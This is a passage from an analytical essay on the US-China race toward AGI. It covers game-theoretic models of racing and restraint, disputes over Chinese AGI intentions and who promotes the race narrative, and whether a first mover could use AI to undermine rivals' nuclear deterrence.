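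Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also causes the shared cost. It gains if:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and the game becomes a trust dilemma. For example, if *x* is 0.3, accelerating is worth a fifth of the difference in value between coming first and coming second, so restraint becomes possible once the harm from the shared danger exceeds that amount.

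If a country's rival accelerates, both countries will suffer *c* whether or not the first country joins in. Joining in raises its own chance from *x* to 0.5 with no further loss, so it should always accelerate. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, and in this model fear of catastrophe alone cannot end a race that has already begun.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, the two countries earn returns from AI, and each can respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can deter both from accelerating, provided that they earn more by going steadily than they would if both accelerated. That condition may not hold, because AI companies make money by selling each new model. The threat also weakens as AGI approaches,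 because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out, so an agreement would become harder to keep.

The model treats the countries as identical and assumes they agree about the benefits and the dangers. It also takes restraint to mean only keeping to the baseline pace, at which AGI still arrives and one country is still first. Katzke and Futerman have in mind an agreement not to build superintelligence at all, so RAND's result is more informative about slowing a race than about calling it off.

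### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers, not figures from these papers, to show how the choice depends on the danger. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, winning is worth 6, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −4 to both. Let *q* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do.

A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 6 − 10*q*. Its rival can expect −4*q*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 3(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 3 − 7*q*.

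| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | How likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | −0.4 | 2.3 | Restraint never pays |
| 30% | 4 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.9 | At least 68% |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | At least 33% |

If the danger of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 5, more than the 4 from mutual restraint, and racing is also better than holding back while the rival races. Above 20 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 4 and the game becomes a trust dilemma. But a government that puts the danger at 30 per cent should hold back only if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too. Greater danger lowers that threshold, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections would not have to be perfect. Mutual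 racing remains an equilibrium, however, at every level of danger short of certain catastrophe.

This last result depends on the danger being the same with one racer as with two. Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that changing it would change the game. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent with one racer and 60 per cent with two, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Few governments are likely to believe in a danger that large, but the example shows that in some versions of the game mutual racing is not inevitable.

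The two governments might also disagree about the danger. Suppose that Washington puts the chance of a race ending in catastrophe at 30 per cent and Beijing puts it at 10 per cent. Beijing would race whatever it expected Washington to do. If Washington knew this, it would race too, despite its higher estimate of the risk. Because one optimistic government is enough to start a race, evidence about loss of control would do most to support restraint if both governments saw it and drew similar conclusions.

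### More competitors and more information

An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), examines how much safety teams give up when they compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in their ability to build it, and each can go faster by relaxing its safety precautions (EA Forum, *AI race*). The model applies to any technology with these features where the first team to succeed takes a disproportionate share of the benefits.

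The danger can increase when there are more teams, or when the teams are more hostile and so mind more about losing to each other. This is especially so when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* reports in its abstract that the danger also increases when the teams know more about each other, and describes this as surprising. This is probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few precautions would put it ahead, and the leader, knowing this, has a reason to cut some too.

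This complicates Kreps's case for openness. She wants rivals to see enough of each other's progress to avoid a miscalculation that leads to war, but the same information could encourage them to take more risks in development. Knowing that a rival is being careful may be more reassuring than knowing only that it is close behind. Inspections would avoid some of this problem if they could be designed to reveal safety practices without revealing capabilities.

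The finding about the number of teams matters for proposals that cover only Washington and Beijing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. They warn that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. Most of those projects could not have afforded the computing power that leading companies now use, so the number of serious competitors is much smaller, though still more than two.

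### If the rival races anyway

Supporters of racing reply that if China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint only ensures that China wins. In RAND's model and in the illustration above, a country that is certain its rival will race should indeed race too. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on that case. It suggests that human extinction may be so much worse than foreign domination that restraint could still be right, but does not rely on this.

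Katzke and Futerman unintentionally show how persuasive the reply can be. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would go ahead, even though it would be risking everyone's lives.

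Critics of racing dispute the example's assumption that the 20 per cent is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that China is much more likely to race if the United States does, because Chinese leaders would take an American race as a sign that restraint was hopeless. If holding back reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5, it would become the safer choice for the United States in the same example. Announcing that China is certain to race could therefore help cause it to race.

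The United States also has more choices than the games allow. In most of these games, each country decides once, without knowing what the other has done. A real government could hold back, watch its rival, and resume if it saw signs of a race. How much it would lose by waiting depends on how quickly it could detect the rival's project and catch up. If a lead of a few months were decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, it might discover the project too late, but if it could still catch up, it would lose much less by trying restraint than it does in the simple model.

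Governments might also change the payoffs. *Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, so well-designed institutions could make cooperation the better choice whatever others did. Unlike in a trust dilemma, a country would not need to be confident that its rival would cooperate. For this to work, countries that refused to cooperate would have to lose something they valued, and a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage might accept the loss.

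The critics make a strong case that racing is not always in a country's interest. They have not shown that restraint is always better, and a government that thinks the danger is small will not find their models persuasive. Where neither choice is clearly better, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to hold back.

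## The case that there is no single race to win

In the game models, Washington and Beijing face the same choice, to race for AGI or hold back. This assumes that there is one prize and that both governments want it. Some critics doubt that inventing AGI first is such a prize, because they think a country gains power from AI by using it widely, whoever invents it. Others doubt that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence at all. Either group could be right even if the other is wrong, because China could be racing for something of little value or ignoring something of great value.

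### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving and has uses in almost every industry, but its economic benefits take decades to arrive because firms have to reorganise around it. Ding thinks the spread of these technologies through a country's economy explains the rise of leading powers in past industrial revolutions better than the common explanation, dominance of the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and the many American mechanical engineers who could adapt them from one trade to another. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics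 but didn't overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use.

If AI follows this pattern, a few hundred brilliant researchers matter less than a large number of ordinary engineers who can make a model useful in a hospital or a shipyard. But in all of Ding's cases people had to adapt the technology, and an AGI might do much of that work itself, so his history is a better guide to AI that remains a tool than to an intelligence explosion.

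*National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares a major innovation to a change in the environment, which helps some species and harms others. Railways, for example, benefited countries that had the raw materials for steel. The paper suggests that AI that needs a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already collect it on their own populations. On this view, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains most from it.

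The CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, also allows for either country to lose power and influence as AGI develops, so an American breakthrough would not necessarily benefit the United States. It could worry allies. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that many countries would be uneasy if the United States alone had superintelligence, and would doubt that it would act responsibly. A breakthrough could also anger voters if AI displaces American workers who have no adequate safety net, as an opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns it will.

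Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu applied the argument to American companies in an August 2025 newspaper essay, "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I." They wrote that nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive, and that fixating on it alienates the public and wastes chances to use existing technology. They feared that the United States would fall behind China, which they thought was far less concerned with surpassing human intelligence.

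Five months earlier, Schmidt had co-written the paper that proposed MAIM. The essay and the paper agree that a crash programme is unwise, but they describe China differently. MAIM works only if Beijing watches American AI closely and fears superintelligence enough to sabotage its development. In the essay, China is much more interested in everyday uses of AI. Chinese leaders could fear superintelligence without wanting to build it, but if they give it little thought, they are unlikely to threaten anyone over it soon.

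### Who leads in diffusion

The Cipher Brief article argues that China is probably ahead in putting AI to use. It reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

These figures show how far Chinese technology has spread, but downloads do not measure gains in productivity. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its own economy, and that observers overrate its power as a result. People who agree that diffusion matters most can therefore still disagree about who is winning.

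The same article applies the point to war. It argues that armed forces need models tested, certified and fitted to a particular task, and that the American military can take more than a year to certify one. If the best American models are only a few months ahead, that delay could cancel the lead before any soldier benefits from it. This is a good argument against judging military power by benchmark scores, but it would not apply to a system capable enough to redesign the procurement process or make existing weapons obsolete.

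Chip controls can still be useful even if there is no single race. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School said that American policy had slowed innovation at the leading Chinese laboratories but might harm American interests in the long run. The expert also saw "no single war between the U.S. and China" but several at once, with diffusion as the end game.

### What Chinese plans say about AGI

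The best-known Chinese document, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, although the goal of leading the world sounds like a race. One commercial forecast of China's ordinary AI market was only slightly lower.

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, found that the 2017 plan mentions AGI once, in a passing reference to mathematical models and theories. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes the same line as evidence that AGI was a research target from the start. The two also disagree about later documents:

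| Event | Evidence that AGI is central | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Xi urged officials to seize the opportunity and win the advantage | Xi did not mention AGI, and state television's headline called for an "application-oriented approach" |
| The State Council's "AI+" plan, August 2025 | It sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and relies on AI agents and large models | It makes no direct reference to AGI and mostly concerns adoption |

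The television headline comes from AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, which concludes that Chinese policymakers care much more about near-term adoption than about AGI. Jamestown describes the AI+ plan as a benchmark for "applied AGI", but that term is Jamestown's own. A government that never expected human-level AI could have adopted every measure Jamestown lists.

Chan is less convincing when he argues, as Luong does, that the Chinese term for AGI means only broadly capable AI. He cites a People's Daily article that explained the Politburo's use of the term in 2023. But the article also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as making inferences in a human-like way. That is closer to the American idea of AGI than Chan suggests.

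Jamestown's best evidence concerns China's state-backed AGI programmes. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths" to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai have since started their own AGI programmes.

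Some of these programmes clearly aim at something like AGI, but they do not look like a crash programme. Inner Mongolia held a competition for about 120 companies, and Anhui offered winning projects financing and, in some cases, subsidies of several million dollars. Jamestown's stronger argument is that Beijing sees frontier research and diffusion as supporting each other. If so, a plan focused on factories and hospitals does not rule out an interest in AGI.

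### What Chinese spending shows

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the race has already begun. It cites Chinese announcements of about a quarter of a trillion dollars in infrastructure investment, which it says "could be viewed" as the start of a national superintelligence strategy. The figure adjusts for lower prices in China, so it is larger than the sum at market exchange rates. Like the Chinese spending that Anthropic cites, this investment could serve ordinary industry just as well.

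The Wire China reports no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. It describes a government trying to supply computing power and data to firms of every size, so that China can move away from an economy based on cheap exports. Spending totals fit this account better than they fit the idea of a wealthy state running an all-out race. Even the highest estimate of Chinese cloud companies' AI investment in 2025 was under a third of what four American companies spent.

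### What the companies want

Chinese AI companies are much more open about AGI than their government is. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." The head of Zhipu, now Z.ai, says his company exists to explore what AGI is, and Moonshot's founder chose its name because he regarded AGI as a moonshot. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, to be followed by a superintelligence able to improve itself.

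On 4 October NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that people in the United States were taking notice. This makes it hard to argue that the idea is foreign to China. Jamestown cites Wu's speech as a sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary, but Wu heads a company that sells cloud computing, so his speech is weak evidence of the Party-state's views. The Cipher Brief describes competing businesses with different motives. Zhipu earns most of its revenue from services to other companies, MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from customers abroad, and DeepSeek released its models openly to attract researchers.

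The Chinese government knows what these companies want. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder to a meeting early in 2026. The government may share the companies' goal, or it may simply value successful firms whatever their founders believe.

Chinese executives also tend to describe AGI as less urgent than American executives do. Chan finds that they rarely predict that it will arrive within a few years or suggest that the winner will take everything. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once somebody has shown that it works. A country that expects to replicate advances quickly has less reason to spend money on being first.

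Chinese companies' ambitions matter even if Beijing does not share them, because a private laboratory could lose control of a powerful system without any government ordering a race. Evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI therefore weakens the case for an American crash programme more than it weakens the case for worrying about Chinese AI.

### Signs of a state-led race

A secret programme might leave no trace in published plans, so Chan proposes three tests based on what Beijing does:

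- **Chips.** A government sprinting towards AGI would import as many advanced chips as it could. Beijing hesitated over Nvidia's H200, because it also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.
- **Computing power.** It would probably take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Beijing is instead building a national computing network slowly, to make better use of scattered facilities.
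- **Open models.** It would keep its best models secret. Beijing has promoted their open release.

When Chan wrote in February 2026, China's behaviour did not fit an all-out race on any of these tests. The American government has not always behaved like a racer either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington allowed H200 chips to be sold to China under certain conditions. The chips could have helped a supposed rival catch up, but China was reluctant to buy them.

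The tests are not conclusive. A government preparing for a long contest might accept worse chips now so that Washington could not cut off its supply later. The evidence on open models has also changed. According to CNAS, Beijing's draft export rules for AI models signal a potential shift away from open weights. By Chan's reasoning this deserves attention, though the rules might also be meant to protect valuable products from foreign competitors.

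### Who promotes the race story

Many Americans are confident that China is racing, even though the evidence is mixed. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

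Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim took up the subject again in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). They trace how the technology industry has used the China argument since 2017 and which policies that argument helped to advance. One of the four had previewed the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

They find that fear of losing to China took hold in the United States after the State Council published its 2017 plan. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he said that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Military suppliers made similar arguments for more defence spending. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, received a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir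 won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Fortune (2020) noted that Schmidt was warning about China while he had investments in AI start-ups and a huge holding in Google's parent company. In 2021 he chaired a national commission that called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he and Schmidt co-authored a paper warning against a bid for monopoly.

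Officials under President Biden used the idea of a race to justify restricting chip exports, partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Under President Trump, the same idea became an argument for deregulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to almost any proposal could get it through Washington.

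Financial interest explains only part of the race story. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces another part to researchers who first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and says their concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund two of the institutions that shaped Biden's policy. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so promoters and critics of the race story have sometimes had the same funder.

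People with something to gain from a claim may still be right, and the Transformer article accepts that some of them sincerely believe it. Research into who spread the story cannot show what Beijing intends, but it does give readers a reason not to treat repetition as confirmation, since officials who rely on the same commission are all drawing on one source.

### The bomber and missile gaps

Americans have overestimated a rival's progress before. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet bombers apparently circled back to fly past the crowd twice. American analysts then predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of bombers within a few years, and Congress paid for more American ones to close the "bomber gap". From 1956, photographs of Soviet airfields taken by American U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers than predicted.

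In the late 1950s defence officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and was used to justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens. Lovely compares this with the Commission's unsupported claim about AGI, and notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was warning of a "compute gap" in the same month.

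The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence before spending money, but it does not show what China wants. American officials overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, but they were right that it wanted them, and it later built them in large numbers. Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimate by boasting. Beijing has made no comparable boast about AGI, which removes one source of exaggeration but could also mean that it is hiding its plans.

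The earlier errors were also easier to correct, because analysts could count bombers in photographs of an airfield, but they cannot tell from photographs of a data centre what its chips are doing.

### If Beijing changes its mind

Supporters of racing can accept all the evidence of Chinese indifference and still argue that the indifference may not last. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warned about what China could do once its leaders "wake up" to AGI. According to the Kritik Bakis essay, China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first.

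The essay does not try to predict which view of AI is correct. It asks three questions: whether superintelligence is achievable soon, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing. The answers produce eight possible worlds, and the best American policy differs between them. Superintelligence is achievable in four:

| Copying a breakthrough | China | What the essay suggests |
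|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, with strict secrecy and export controls |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and go slowly enough for safety work to keep up |
| Easy | Racing | Race defensively, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks |
| Easy | Not racing | Holding back becomes more attractive, though China might be racing in secret |

A Manhattan Project is a serious option in only one of these worlds. According to the essay, a single national champion would add little security if copying is easy, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The essay also argues that if China is not racing, the United States would probably not need a wartime mobilisation even to reach superintelligence. Anyone who wants a crash programme now therefore has to be fairly confident about all three answers.

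American policy can also influence China's choice, as critics of racing have warned. The essay says this choice will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing, so a highly publicised American programme could prompt a Chinese one. Watching Chan's indicators more closely might give Washington some warning without that risk.

It is unclear how much warning the United States would get if China decided to race. Chinese leaders could change their minds in a day, but producing millions of advanced chips would take longer. However, many of the data centres a country builds to spread AI through its economy can also train new models. The more successful China's diffusion strategy is, the more computing power Beijing could redirect to training.

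Misreading that decision could be dangerous. At an online event, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including military strikes on data centres. The agencies would have to distinguish a sprint for superintelligence from an ordinary expansion of cloud computing, and specialists cannot agree even on what Beijing's published plans mean.

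## Would the first country gain a decisive and lasting lead?

How much Washington should fear a Chinese sprint for superintelligence depends on what a country would gain by getting there first. The case for winning and the case for sabotage both depend on the premise that the first country would gain a decisive advantage. To gain one, it would have to use AI to take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI research would also have to speed up enough to turn a small lead into a large one, and the lead would have to last until the country had built new weapons and learned to use them.

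### Superweapons and their limits

Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that superintelligence might produce. Some, such as next-generation drones and devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, would leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Others would undermine it, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could not hide, a way of locating every mobile launcher, a shield against ballistic missiles, and a "fog of war machine" that confuses an enemy with elaborate deceptions. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", because a superintelligence would speed up all military invention. They do not say how likely any of these weapons is.

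A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that if such weapons worked, the leader would quickly become the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. The commentary leaves open whether nuclear arsenals would be that vulnerable.

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that the first country to build AGI would not gain a decisive and lasting lead. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If a superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, he argues, then people can imagine it defeating any defence, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such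 power.

Fearon therefore begins by arguing that a superintelligence could not predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private. It also could not reliably forecast a unique event that depended on thousands of hidden interactions, such as a nuclear first strike.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* and explained it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They see three ways an attacker could remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"; cut the rival's leaders off from their forces; or shoot down whatever missiles survived.

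### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines instead. But the ocean distorts sound, commercial shipping adds noise, and designers make submarines as quiet as they can. Nuclear submarines have so much trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

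AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals, such as sonar readings, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites may detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a large constellation of radar satellites, supplemented by satellites that send pulses of light into the sea. In clear weather, those pulses can detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

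The plan relies heavily on the drones, because the satellites would show a submarine's position only briefly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where they could sabotage foreign sensors. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

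One side has sometimes adapted too slowly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could create a similar period of vulnerability, but they say the Navy never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike, even in those decades.

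Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs of the launchers China has paraded through Beijing could be used to train a recognition system. The system would only have to narrow each truck's location to an area the attacker could cover with nuclear warheads.

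But many of the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, move the real ones at night or under cloud, and drive them faster so that the search area grows. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. A country can do most of this without matching its rival's AI.

### Missile shields and command systems

A missile shield would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help predict the missiles' paths and tell warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from data on an enemy's decoys, which the enemy could hide or corrupt by disguising its missile tests. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

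Attackers can also send missiles on unpredictable paths or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. He adds that a country facing a near-perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A country with a working shield might therefore still worry about bombs already in its cities.

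Command systems are the part of a nuclear force that AI seems most likely to threaten soon, because an attack on them could consist mainly of software. America's command system has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and command centres. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattacks as the largest uncertainty in their assessment. An attacker that delayed a rival's orders might gain time to find the rival's submarines and launchers.

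The defender can respond by separating its most important systems from outside networks ("air-gapping") and by keeping several independent ways to send an order. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. Destroying a government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The letters may contain an order to fire.

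### How certain an attacker would have to be

The attacker would have to succeed against all these systems at nearly the same moment. Missing even one submarine could be catastrophic, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody could rehearse the attack against the real targets, and a trial cyberattack might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if the AI were right, the president would find it hard to act without some way to check the claim.

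Fearon's argument holds even if the defender loses most of its weapons. He compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Nuclear weapons turn the contest into something like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of destruction. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that used AI to multiply its wealth many times over would still struggle to dictate terms to a nuclear rival on anything the rival considered vital.

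Some strategists would settle for less than total success. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which means destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation. Supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Most academic theorists, however, think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal would achieve little if the rest could still devastate the attacker. AI could make damage limitation more effective, so a government that believes in the policy might take bigger risks than Fearon expects, though the threat of retaliation would still deter it to some extent.

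### Whether AI could make disarmament affordable

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike has been impractical so far, but attributes this to cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its rival's shield by building more missiles. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, and that only the leading country would benefit. In his example, the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, so building a shield becomes worthwhile.

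That example works only if interceptors become 100 times cheaper. The tenfold saving he predicts would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of the missile it stops, and the attacker would still have cheap decoys.

The tenfold saving is also hard to reach from his own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and finance, legal work and other overheads take another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the product. If AI made all the research and overheads free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials.

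Pimpale replies that the price of bought parts also includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly the cost of research and testing, spread over a small number of sales. But a shield with tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, so AI could save less on each one. His argument makes a cheaper shield plausible without showing that the leader could outbuild every countermeasure.

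### Why fear of disarmament matters

A rival can become more dangerous merely by suspecting that it might lose its deterrent. Pimpale expects a country with that fear to build more weapons, leave its leaders less time to decide, and rely more on launching missiles when warned of an attack. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article, adds that governments worried about their command systems may want fewer steps between a decision and a launch.

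Several countermeasures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often. A government that communicates less with its forces is harder to spy on but may have more trouble correcting a mistake. If it lets junior officers order a launch, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but more people can start a war.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in risky ways in its nuclear forces. A state that feared a disarming first strike might rely more on AI in its early-warning system to gain a few minutes to respond. Developers would have to train that system on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large set of data on real ones. Its operators might also trust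 it too much, which Horowitz considers especially likely when a technology is new and people overestimate what it can do.

Horowitz recalls a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system signalled incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the machine was wrong and reported a malfunction. If officers trust a future system more, they might not question its alarm. Horowitz stresses that there is little evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI, and that fear of accidents could make them more careful.

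The scholar Edward Geist expects AI to be more useful for deception than for finding weapons. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks it could work as a "fog of war machine" that helps nuclear deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues put the same machine on their list of superweapons. It could hide an attacker's preparations as well as a defender's submarines and launchers. Since the attacker has to find nearly all the defender's weapons and the defender has to save only a few, more deception would probably help the defender more.

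Fearon thinks a deliberate attempt at a disarming strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. Telling leaders that superintelligence will make their deterrent useless could increase that danger even if the claim is false.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

All the countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the important question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. If so, that country would be vulnerable for a while. A self-accelerating research programme is the most likely cause.

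AI already helps laboratories with their research, though this falls well short of an intelligence recursion. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

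A rough calculation shows why these two findings are compatible. Suppose AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The job then takes 74 per cent as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90 per cent to make research ten times as fast.

This calculation leaves out some important effects. Progress would be faster if AI carried out useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and slower if there were too few chips to run them. But most of the acceleration could come late, because research speeds up by only about a ninth when AI's share goes from zero to 10 per cent, whereas it doubles in pace when the share goes from 80 to 90 per cent. The pace has not doubled so far, which is good evidence that a recursion has not begun, but much weaker evidence that one will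 not begin soon.

Forecasts support the more worrying view. In a paper that the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in September, more than 20 researchers said that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the three most-cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all regard an intelligence explosion as a credible risk. Their judgement is a reason to prepare for one, but it doesn't show how much faster research would become or how soon progress would level off.

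### How long a lead would last

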